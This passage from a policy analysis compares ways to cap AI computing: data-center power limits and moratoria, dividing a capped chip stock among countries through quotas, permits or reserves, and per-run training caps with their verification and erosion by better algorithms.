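Power is a convenient basis for a limit because officials usually know about a data center's planned power use before construction starts. A developer has to ask a utility for a connection, and the utility then meters the electricity. Officials can therefore check a power limit without access to the chips or the work they do.

A power limit restricts computing only indirectly:

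computing capacity = power × computing per unit of power

Efficiency varies widely between data centers. A 25 MW site could run about 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data center, or 32,000 at that of Colossus 2. If efficiency kept rising at the rate Burns found, a 25 MW site that started at the efficiency of Colossus 2 could run four times as many after four and a half years, or about 127,000. It would then exceed Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s without using more electricity.

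A limit in megawatts also doesn't distinguish AI from other computing. New York's order could delay a 60 MW data center for email, business records and streaming video but allow a 49 MW site full of AI chips. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the smaller site could hold 62,000 H100-equivalents and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 47 days.

The federal bill's tests for dense racks and liquid cooling are meant to separate AI from other computing. They work reasonably well now because AI servers run hotter than most others. But the tests measure a data center's design rather than its use, and companies may also install denser, liquid-cooled racks for ordinary computing.

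Developers can also split a project into smaller ones. The law firm Davis Polk suggests that clients consider restructuring their projects to stay below 50 MW. To keep each site below 25 MW, Amazon would have to split its 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle into 42 sites. This would make the chips harder to find, and a ceiling on FLOP/s would have the same effect.

### Less computing or computing elsewhere

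The computing capacity that the industry can add in a year is limited by how many chips it can make and power. A limit on construction reduces the capacity added only if it makes buildings or electricity scarcer than chips. In late 2025, memory was perhaps the tightest constraint, and a company that lost one site could usually put the same chips in another.

Local bans affect little capacity compared with the amount under construction. If the world adds 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, in line with the recent trend, they will need about 26,000 MW at the efficiency of Colossus 2. If the November measures stopped 1,000 MW of AI projects (an illustrative figure), companies would have to find new sites for about 4% of that year's chips. This would take time and money but probably wouldn't leave many chips unused.

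Local officials in Ohio said the November votes had already led a developer to abandon one large project, according to WBNOWQCT's *Voters approve charter amendments last week that restrict data centers* (2026). The developer may still build it elsewhere. In March, before the votes, Kasler (2026) quoted Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, as saying that data centers were moving out of central Ohio to other parts of the state. Diorio also warned that moratoria would deter future investment, a claim that serves the group's members.

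Restrictions could reduce the total if they became common enough. Ohio already had 125 local data center moratoriums before the November votes (Rogelberg, 2026), and 70% of Americans told Gallup they oppose AI data centers in their area. If developers struggled to find suitable sites with enough power, delays would start to leave chips idle, and companies would order fewer.

A national moratorium would have a much larger effect, because most new AI computing capacity goes to the United States. On its own, it would encourage companies to build abroad, where American officials would find it harder to inspect the chips. The export ban in Sanders's bill would prevent much of that. American designers would then have few places to sell new chips legally, so the two provisions together could have almost the same effect as halting production of those chips, though Huawei could keep making chips for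 China.

Even this moratorium would leave existing American data centers running. It would pressure AI companies to accept federal approval of their products, since they could not expand without it, but it would not restrict what they trained in the meantime.

### Effects on other users

New York's order covers cloud computing in general, so a shortage of new data centers there could raise costs for businesses that don't use AI. These businesses might suffer more than AI companies, because data center owners who can't add power will give their space to the customers who pay most, and GPU rental prices were already rising in 2026. Owners of existing data centers would gain, as chip owners would under a production quota.

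Scientists are exempt in New York but not under the federal bill. Only the largest scientific supercomputers use more than 20 MW, but a smaller one could still be covered if researchers used it for AI "at scale".

Communities lose construction work and property tax revenue when a data center project goes elsewhere, which is why officials in and around Jay asked Maine's governor for an exemption. Keeping a data center out of town spares residents its noise and demand for local water, but it may do little for their electricity bills if the company builds in the next county and draws power from the same regional grid.

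## Dividing a capped total among states and firms

A binding cap on how many chips the world may make or hold would need a rule for who gets them, unlike a local ban on data centers, which leaves companies free to put their chips elsewhere. Dividing production quotas among manufacturers, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would determine who may make chips but not who may buy them. Without a further rule, the chips would go to the highest bidders. Sastry and colleagues warn that a quota on its own lets a government choose among buyers only by pricing some of them out.

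*Plan A*, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), is one of the few plans to go further. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040, and participating countries let their production of computing and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. The US cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, nearly 100 times the world's projected stock at the end of 2026. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), permits go to the highest bidder, and owners can trade them freely.

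### One total divided three ways

Suppose governments cap the world's stock at 100 million H100-equivalents when 80 million already exist. All numbers here are illustrative. The starting shares follow the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the EU at 5%. In the last column, negotiators set aside 20 million for the EU and other countries, then split the rest three to one between the United States and China.

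| Millions of H100-equivalents | Held at the start | Shares by present holdings | Equal shares per person | Negotiated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 75 | 4 | 60 |
| China | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| European Union | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| All other countries | 4 | 5 | 73 | 12 |

Dividing the total in proportion to present holdings would let everyone grow by a quarter, but the United States would get 15 million of the 20 million new chips. The negotiated ratio would keep the United States at its present number and give all the new chips to others. Equal shares per person would require the United States to give up 56 million chips and would let countries outside the three big blocs hold 18 times as many as they have now, far more than they could soon buy or power.

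No American government is likely to sign the per-person version. Most other countries would dislike shares based on present holdings, but few of them make advanced chips, so they could do little to block a deal. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that once an agreement exists, states would join to keep their access to advanced chips, whether or not they initially liked its terms. Chip-producing states would have no reason to supply a "compute haven" that stayed outside the agreement to attract unsafe projects.

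### Present holdings and the baseline date

Emissions regulators call allocation by past use "grandfathering". Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give the usual formula:

allowance = scaling factor × past use

The regulator lowers the scaling factor, which is below 1, over time. Bornstein and Bedi prefer a different formula for their own proposal, which would limit the power companies use for inference:

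allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output here means the computation a company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs for each operation. Companies that use less power per operation than the benchmark have allowances left over to sell. The assistance factor lets the regulator give some companies more or less. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances for every company, because OpenAI would have to turn away users if it got no more than a small firm.

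The formula rewards efficiency but does not cap the total. A company that doubles its output gets twice the allowance. If the industry's computing grew 2.6-fold in a year, the regulator would have to cut the benchmark by 62% to keep the total constant.

Grandfathering fixes the total, but it gives everyone a reason to buy chips before the baseline date. If China in the example bought 3 million extra chips just before the count, its share would rise from 15% to 18%, and it would receive about 3 million more permits for as long as the rule lasted. The United States would lose 2.7 million permits without having done anything. Announcing the baseline date in advance would invite a rush like the one before the 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory. Equal shares per person avoid this problem because a country can't quickly increase its population. A negotiated ratio only partly avoids it, because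 each side would want to enter the talks with as many chips as possible.

Regulators could choose a baseline date that has already passed, but the world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, so a baseline only a year old could leave out two-thirds of them. The EU's carbon market uses a two-year rolling average of output, according to Bornstein and Bedi. A rolling average reduces the effect of a last-minute rush, but companies can still earn future permits by expanding now.

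Smuggled chips would cause a further dispute. If they counted toward China's holdings, the United States would be rewarding violations of its own export controls, but if they didn't, their owners would have a strong reason to keep them hidden. An amnesty might be justified despite political objections, because inspectors have few other ways to find small clusters.

### A ratio between the United States and China

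Nobody seems to have published a specific ratio for the United States and China to negotiate. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar proposed a 10% ceiling for China as US policy, not as an offer, and called for an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" in computing.

Even the current division of computing is uncertain. The Paris Peace Forum's shares imply that the United States has five times as much as China, while AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If the two countries divided 90 million H100-equivalents, China would get 15 million at 5 to 1 and about 7 million at 12 to 1.

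*Plan A* has national caps, but *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review on the forum LessWrong, sees no obvious point on which the United States and China would settle. The review discusses robots, where China leads. It argues that per-person caps would shrink China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on present numbers. For chips, where the United States leads, the two governments would presumably swap positions.

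The best-known precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference, the British, French and Italian governments were open to limits partly because their voters were tired of military spending. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 after failing to win parity. A chip ratio of 5 to 1 would be much more lopsided, and China would be accepting it while its chip industry was growing.

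Some Americans object to any ratio. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns against enforceable limits, arguing that they would help other countries catch up. It cites the naval treaty as an example of what such talks can produce.

The two governments would also need a way to settle disputes once they had agreed on shares. A critique of *Plan A*, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the scenario has no procedure for this beyond bargaining and threats, and doubts that either country would sign on those terms. A *Plan A* co-author replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but thought even a loose arrangement would be better than none.

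### Approved uses and a compute reserve

Governments could instead allocate chips according to what buyers want to do with them. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments buy most or all cutting-edge chips at market prices, then resell or rent them out at a controlled rate. Every six months, the reserve might review the evidence and, if AI seemed to be advancing too fast, fill only half of each order. It could keep the remaining chips for at least another six months, renting them out in the meantime for graphics or less risky AI projects. It could also refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted.

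Manufacturers would still sell everything they made, so they would keep investing in new factories and have less reason to oppose a reserve than a quota. Countries would have a strong reason to join if the reserve was the main source of advanced chips. But the reserve would be expensive. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have historically, $100 billion of chips would lose about $23 billion in value during a year in storage. Sastry and colleagues also worry about how much power the reserve would give to member states and the officials running it.

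Scher and colleagues write that the technical body in MIRI's draft agreement would keep a list of approved AI techniques. The list would control how owners use their chips but wouldn't determine who gets new ones.

Approval can also depend on politics, as with the investment conditions in the draft US export rule that Alper and Nellis described.

### Auctions and tradable permits

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for the computation used in high-stakes training runs. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. For example, for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a careful developer might need permits for 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and a careless one permits for 1.5 × 10^26. Regulators could apply this to chips, but the number of permits would no longer fix the amount of computing. If the average requirement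 fell from 1 permit per unit of computing to 0.8, the same permits would cover 25% more computing.

Permits separate the question of who receives a share from the question of who uses the chips. Bornstein and Bedi's model shows how. A company chooses the amount of computing, *x*, that best balances performance against cost, which gives

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where *a* is the cost of a unit of computing, *b* is the price of a permit and *k* describes how performance improves with more computing. If *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.01, a company uses 10 units when permits cost nothing and about 7 when they cost 0.01 each. The company's free allowance does not appear in the formula. A larger allowance makes the company richer, because it has more permits to sell or fewer to buy, but doesn't change how much computing it uses.

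Trading permits would therefore make equal shares per person much less disruptive than they look in the table. If a permit cost $3,000 a year (an illustrative price), the United States could keep its 60 million H100-equivalents by buying 56 million permits for $168 billion a year. That is about a sixth of what the industry invested in AI in 2026. Almost all the money would go to countries outside the three big blocs. The obstacle would be political, since Congress would have to accept large annual payments to other countries, including China.

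The model assumes that companies can always buy permits at a fixed price. In a real market, a large company might buy extra permits to keep them from competitors, and a startup might be unable to borrow enough to bid. Growiec and colleagues expect ownership to stay concentrated under *Plan A*'s auctions, because the permits go to whoever can pay most. Giving existing owners free permits could be worse, since at $3,000 a permit, the 71% share of the five largest US cloud companies would be worth $213 billion a year. Bornstein and Bedi suggest giving a lower assistance factor to companies that behave as monopolies.

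With an auction, governments would collect that money instead. In *Plan A*, the money funds a citizens' dividend, according to a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox. The dividend reaches $45,000 a year in 2032. Paying that to 340 million Americans would cost about $15 trillion, roughly what permits for 80 million robots would raise at the scenario's price of $200,000 each. Both figures depend on the scenario's forecast of explosive economic growth.

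Séb Krier objects that Plan A "creates state-administered scarcity rents", meaning income that exists only because the state has made something scarce. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the plan creates a central planner and argues that it would put more companies at the frontier and give more countries a say. However, a government that depended on permit revenue would have a financial interest in how tight the cap was, regardless of the safety evidence.

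In the early years of the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. An oversized cap on chips would probably start to bind sooner than the EU's did, because demand for computing is growing quickly.

Letting owners save permits for later years also risks a sudden jump in computing. A company that saved a fifth of its annual allowance for five years could double its computing in the sixth, if it had the chips. Regulators could prevent this by making permits expire.

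Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under *Plan A*, permits might also extend to consumer chips if their production were heading for about twice its current level, or the chips might be redesigned so that they could not train AI.

### Who uses up a share when computing is rented

An AI chip can be owned in one country, located in a second and used by a customer in a third. When ByteDance rents an American company's chips in Malaysia, regulators could count them toward the US, Malaysian or Chinese share. The 2025 US quotas counted most chips against the host country but counted approved companies' chips against the company. The November 2026 US rule instead depends on where the customer is headquartered.

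Counting chips against their owner's limit is the easiest method to check, because sales leave records. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so their suppliers would hold the permits, and some of those suppliers have competing AI models. Limits on owners can also steer chips toward larger countries. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that the 2025 rule's percentage limits for approved cloud companies would lead each company to concentrate on three middle-group countries, probably big markets such as India and Brazil.

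If chips count against the quota of the country that hosts them, inspectors can compare the total with buildings they can visit. But as ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) points out, sellers can't tell when a country has reached its limit unless someone adds up every company's sales, including those of foreign firms. A host may also have little say over the chips on its territory. NYU Development Research Institute's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* cites a survey of 46 announced AI projects in Africa, worth $12.7 billion, which found that a few global technology companies still controlled the computing. Those projects could use up an African country's quota while serving customers elsewhere.

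Counting compute against the user's share comes closest to measuring who benefits, but it is also the hardest method to enforce, because customers can change from hour to hour. Cloud companies already bill for GPU time by the hour, so they would have the data, but regulators would have to decide who the user is. If a Brazilian bank uses an OpenAI model on chips in Texas, either the bank or OpenAI could be the user. Choosing OpenAI would count much of the world's inference against the United States. Shares for individual companies are harder still to enforce abroad, since the US government would struggle to stop chips from being resold inside China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Such resales would not affect a national total.

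Governments would all have to count chips the same way. If Malaysia counted them by user and China counted them by host, the chips ByteDance rents in Malaysia would appear in neither country's total.

### Objections to unequal access

Governments outside the United States have objected mainly to depending on US decisions. The European Commission complained that the 2025 quotas split the EU. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. A research center at Fudan University, which does not speak for the Chinese government, describes recent US export policy as a new global allocation of AI resources centered on the United States.

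American analysts have made similar points. Rhodium Group inferred that one aim of the 2025 rule was to lock other countries into American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. Egan (2025), of the think tank CNAS, thought the quotas had signaled to other countries that Washington could control their access to computing. The Carnegie Endowment recommended better terms for India, Israel and Poland, which the rule had left out of the favored group.

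Close allies would also do badly if present holdings set their shares. In 2026 the Carnegie Endowment found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's single site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that states without their own frontier models or the hardware to train them must either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind. Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* reports that Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's call for an alliance of mid-sized countries appeals to many leaders who feel they have lost control of their digital infrastructure. Basing shares on present holdings would make it harder for such an alliance to catch up.

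Belfield expects critics to compare a chip agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. In one respect a chip cap looks even worse than the treaty, because countries want computing for hospitals and businesses as well as for power over others.

Giving poorer countries a share of new chips would not help much at first if they lacked the electricity and expertise to run them. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving part of the world's existing computing capacity for those countries at subsidized prices, and helping them build their own in the longer term. Christoph proposes using some of the revenue from permit auctions to fund auditing and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

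The share reserved for universities could be small. One percent of the 100 million H100-equivalents in the example would be about as much as Meta's AI laboratory was using at the end of 2025. The 2025 US rule instead exempted small orders, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) expected the exemption to cover universities and medical institutions.

Regulators would have to decide whether universities and poorer countries could sell their permits. Growiec and colleagues argue against allowing transfers in a similar case, universal basic capital, a proposal to give everyone a stake in companies' profits. If people could transfer their stakes, they argue, the policy would stop reducing inequality. A ban on selling permits would likewise keep computing rights from ending up with the largest companies, but a country without enough data centers would then get no benefit from the permits it couldn't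 use.

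## How hardware limits compare with caps on training runs

If governments cap the total number of chips, they have to decide how to divide that total. A cap on training runs avoids this problem because every developer faces the same limit on each model, however many chips it owns. A per-run cap is therefore easier to negotiate, but it lets the world's computing capacity keep growing, and developers can use that capacity for much besides large training runs.

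### A million chips for 100 days

Suppose a developer runs one million H100s at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips perform

1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The developer could use all of this compute for one training run about seven times as large as the largest known in 2025, or for about 3,500 runs of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which MIRI's ban would begin.

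The chips could instead serve customers. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token. If it used 100 billion weights per token (an illustrative size), the chips could process about 1.7 × 10^16 tokens, or 170,000 a day for each of a billion people. A real service would process fewer, because inference usually achieves a smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than training.

The table shows the most that each limit would let this developer do in the 100 days.

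| Limit | Largest single run | Runs of 10^24 FLOP | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cap | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 3,500 | All of it |
| Stock limit of 75,000 chips per company | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 260 | 7.5% of it |
| Cluster limit of 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,400 | All of it, from 100 clusters |
| Per-run cap of 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 3,500 | All of it |
| Per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 3,500 | All of it |

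A production cap changes nothing at first, because the chips already exist, but it affects whether the developer can have two million of them next year. The stock limit, the ceiling US officials discussed for Chinese buyers of H200s, cuts every use by the same proportion. The cluster limit, from *A Narrow Path*, makes the largest run a hundred times smaller, provided that the clusters don't train together.

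Even the stricter per-run cap lets the developer use every chip. The 3,500 small runs take as much computing as the one forbidden run, so the cap makes sense only if one very large model is much more dangerous than what the developer could learn from thousands of small ones.

### The four limits side by side

| | Production cap | Stock limit | Cluster limit | Per-run cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must observe | Output of a handful of chip, memory and packaging plants | Sales, transfers, rentals and chips already in use | The size of every site and the links between sites | The work that each large site is doing |
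| How it fails | Producers outside the agreement, or faster chips if the cap counts units | Smuggling, renting abroad, buying before the limit starts | Many small sites, or training over slow links | Hidden clusters, or progress that needs no large run |
| How soon it takes effect | Slows growth within months, shrinks the stock only over years | At once for new purchases, slowly for chips already owned | Days for the largest sites, up to two years for the smallest | At once for developers who obey |
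| Legitimate uses it hits | All of them, starting with buyers who can pay least | Everything the capped country or company does | Scientific simulations, university clusters, very large AI services | Large-scale training |
| Reliance on chokepoints | Almost complete | High for imports, low for existing chips | Low, except for tracking new chips | Low, except for tracking new chips |

The limits that are easiest to observe are also the least targeted. Inspectors can check a production cap by comparing memory deliveries with finished chips, without knowing how anyone uses the chips, but the cap affects hospitals as much as AI developers. A per-run cap doesn't affect hospitals, but inspectors have to check what the chips are doing, which is harder to verify than anything else.

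Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors might check compliance with a cap on training runs. Inspectors would first locate the chips and exclude sites too small to matter. Each remaining operator would then record what its chips were used for, a method called compute accounting, and inspectors would verify parts of the record, for example by rerunning some jobs. Finally, the operator would have to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

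This works better for high caps than for low ones. The million chips supply 2.4 billion chip-hours in 100 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 29% of them, which would be very hard to hide, while one of 10^24 FLOP takes 0.03%. If inspectors verified 99% of the chip-hours, the remaining 1% could still perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so they could enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25. Rerunning jobs also requires a data center that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

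People have mostly evaded hardware limits by dividing computing power into smaller units or using hardware located elsewhere. In the 1990s they connected many computers that were each below the export ceiling. Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia that they could not buy. A developer could similarly evade a per-run cap by splitting one training run among several small sites, and Scher and Thiergart expect violators to do this if large runs become illegal. They think inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

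A per-run cap can take effect fastest, because a law-abiding developer can cancel a planned run in a day. Even a complete halt to chip production would act more slowly, because more than 90% of the world's chips would still be working a year later. Limits on buying chips also work quickly, but buyers who get a month's warning can stockpile heavily, as the rush for high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 showed.

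Hardware limits require much more power over the supply chain than caps on training runs do. The EU set its threshold of 10^25 FLOP without controlling any of the factories that make AI chips, because it can fine companies that want to sell in Europe. The United States could design chip quotas for more than a hundred countries only because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. If Chinese memory makers reach large volumes around 2030, a production cap that doesn't include China will become much less effective, but the EU's rule will work as well as before.

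### The case for capping training runs

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why the size of a training run appeals to regulators. Models have become more capable as developers used more computing to train them, regularly enough that researchers describe the pattern with formulas called scaling laws. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals, and more people come to rely on it.

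A developer can easily estimate how much computing a training run will use from the size of the model and the amount of data, so a regulator can require precautions such as better security before training begins. A cloud company can confirm how much computing its customer used without seeing the model. The amount of computing is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might tune a model to score differently on one test, but training it with less computing and the same methods makes it worse at nearly everything.

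Such a threshold would not affect most developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million. Hardly any universities or small companies spend that much on one model. But they also cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller organizations.

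Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve as an "initial filter" for identifying models that regulators should examine, not as a ban. Tests of each model would then determine what its developer had to do. They reasoned that the amount of computing used in training predicts how well a model learns its training data, which predicts its abilities, which predict its risks. Because each link is imperfect, they call computing only a very crude proxy for risk.

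They also argue that stricter requirements should generally come with higher thresholds. MIRI's draft does the opposite, banning training runs at a tenth of the size at which the EU begins to require safety tests. The disagreement is partly about how much harm a mistake would do. If a threshold that only triggers tests catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time, whereas a ban would stop the model altogether. MIRI accepts that some harmless models would be blocked because it thinks one missed model could kill everyone.

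Al Ramiah and colleagues, who would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP, give another reason not to wait for test results. Tests can find only the dangers that someone thought to test for, while a limit on computing also protects against unknown ones. This argument is fair for models far larger than any that exist, but less persuasive for a model the size of last year's, which people have already used for months.

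### Progress without a larger run

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages usually took about 1% as much computing in 2024, though they could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing for pretraining would. Developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning around April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores have risen almost twice as fast since that month as in the two years before.

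A cap on pretraining would miss gains made after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how poorly they predict text and isn't affected by reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 only 137, even though GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions, so small differences may mean little.

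Regulators can fix part of this by counting every stage of training. The EU AI Act's introductory text suggests including fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. This rule is harder to apply because a developer may keep training the same model for years, and other companies may fine-tune their own copies. It also doesn't cover anything that happens after training.

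A per-run cap doesn't limit the computing used to run trained models. The million H100s in the example could run 40 million copies of the 100-billion-weight model around the clock at 50 tokens a second per copy, or 4 million copies at a tenth of the assumed efficiency. These copies could work as AI agents, and some could do AI research, writing code and testing new training methods in runs that stay below the cap. A production cap or a stock limit would restrict the number of agents because agents need chips to run. A cluster limit would hardly affect the number, since agents working on separate tasks can run at separate sites.

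Regulators would learn almost nothing about this kind of research from a list of training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing among uses.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes turning the last of these measurements into a limit. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In one example, a company that devotes about two-thirds of its computing to improving its models would reduce that share to 20%, and the share serving customers would rise from 19% to 51%. Under the same 20% limit, the developer with a million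 H100s could use 200,000 of them to improve its models, enough for 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That allowance would have to cover experiments, reinforcement learning and research agents as well as the main training run.

Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could evade ordinary logging by renting computing elsewhere or labeling its research as something else. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. In the example, 6% of all the computing is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than it takes to train many leading models.

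The rule also depends on a definition that companies would have a strong incentive to stretch. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss some of the real thing. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. Under that definition, the rule would become a stock limit and would no longer protect customers or safety research.

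### How better algorithms weaken each limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Because models in the same generation share the same methods, this comparison shows how much additional computing helps by itself. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data.

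One estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because results differed across the three Llama generations. At the central estimate, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year if training runs stopped growing. Frontier capability has been rising by 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A fixed cap on computing per training run might therefore slow progress by a little less than half, if research on algorithms continued at the same pace.

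Anthropic's recent models suggest that this is already a practical problem. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this total includes reinforcement learning, so counting the later stages of training would not bring these models above 10^26. The caps of 10^27 in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay would have allowed all of these models. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

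backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing, and gives *Plan A* as an example. That plan would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. But 10,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 290 days, and a site of that size is about the smallest that outsiders can find reliably. The objection is strong if the best algorithms are public. It is weaker today, because a hidden cluster would also need Anthropic's methods, and the company keeps those secret.

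Regulators could respond by lowering the cap. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers, instead of 10^26. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of each run.

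If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a cap would have to fall by a factor of ten every 15 months to keep the best permitted model equally capable. A cap of 10^26 would reach 10^24 in about two and a half years, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that hidden violations would become harder to detect as the cap fell. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the cap whenever a new model matches an older one on a broad set of tests with less computing. That would be better than guessing, but regulators would only respond to a more efficient method after someone had used it.

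Hardware limits also weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a violator with a cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s could wait for better algorithms before starting and match a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two years, including the wait, instead of 7.9. Even if chip production halted, after three years of such progress each remaining chip could do the work that took 216 chips at the time of the halt.

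One advantage of production caps and stock limits over per-run caps is that they can also slow the search for better algorithms. Experiments use the same chips as customer services, so a company with fewer chips has to choose between research and customers, which a high per-run cap doesn't force it to do. The effect may be modest, though, since most of the innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* needed only a few chips.

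A very low per-run cap might slow algorithmic progress more than that finding suggests. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, one method saves 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If real methods behave like this, developers under a cap of 10^24 could not get the full gain and might not notice it. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this, so they assumed that improvements help equally at every scale. Their sixfold figure could therefore be too high for runs under a strict cap. A cap of 10^27 would not slow progress in this way, because today's leading developers mostly work below it.

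Another approach is to limit results instead of computing power. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not go past each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining methods reduce the loss, so such a limit would not become outdated as quickly as a cap in FLOP. But it would not cover reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that developers might do more of it to compensate, which could create new risks. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models, including whether they can escape monitoring, with measurements of how much AI contributes to building new AI. These approaches require much more access to a company's work than counting its chips does.

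### Limits that support or duplicate each other

MIRI's draft combines several limits because each one covers a gap in another. A developer could train large models outside the monitored sites without the 16-chip limit, or inside them without the ban on large runs. Scher and colleagues add chip tracking to keep hidden clusters from growing. They also add restrictions on research, because better algorithms would undermine all the other rules.

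Al Ramiah and colleagues make a similar claim about their own plan. They compare hardware controls, chip tracking and legal rules to the legs of a tripod, which collapses if one is missing. That is true if a government is determined to cheat, but overstated for ordinary regulation. The EU's threshold gives regulators information about companies that operate openly, even without hardware controls.

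A production cap and a per-run cap complement each other. The per-run cap limits the largest model developers can train, while the production cap limits how many copies of it they can run and how many experiments they can do. The production cap also reduces the compute overhang that could build up under a per-run cap alone.

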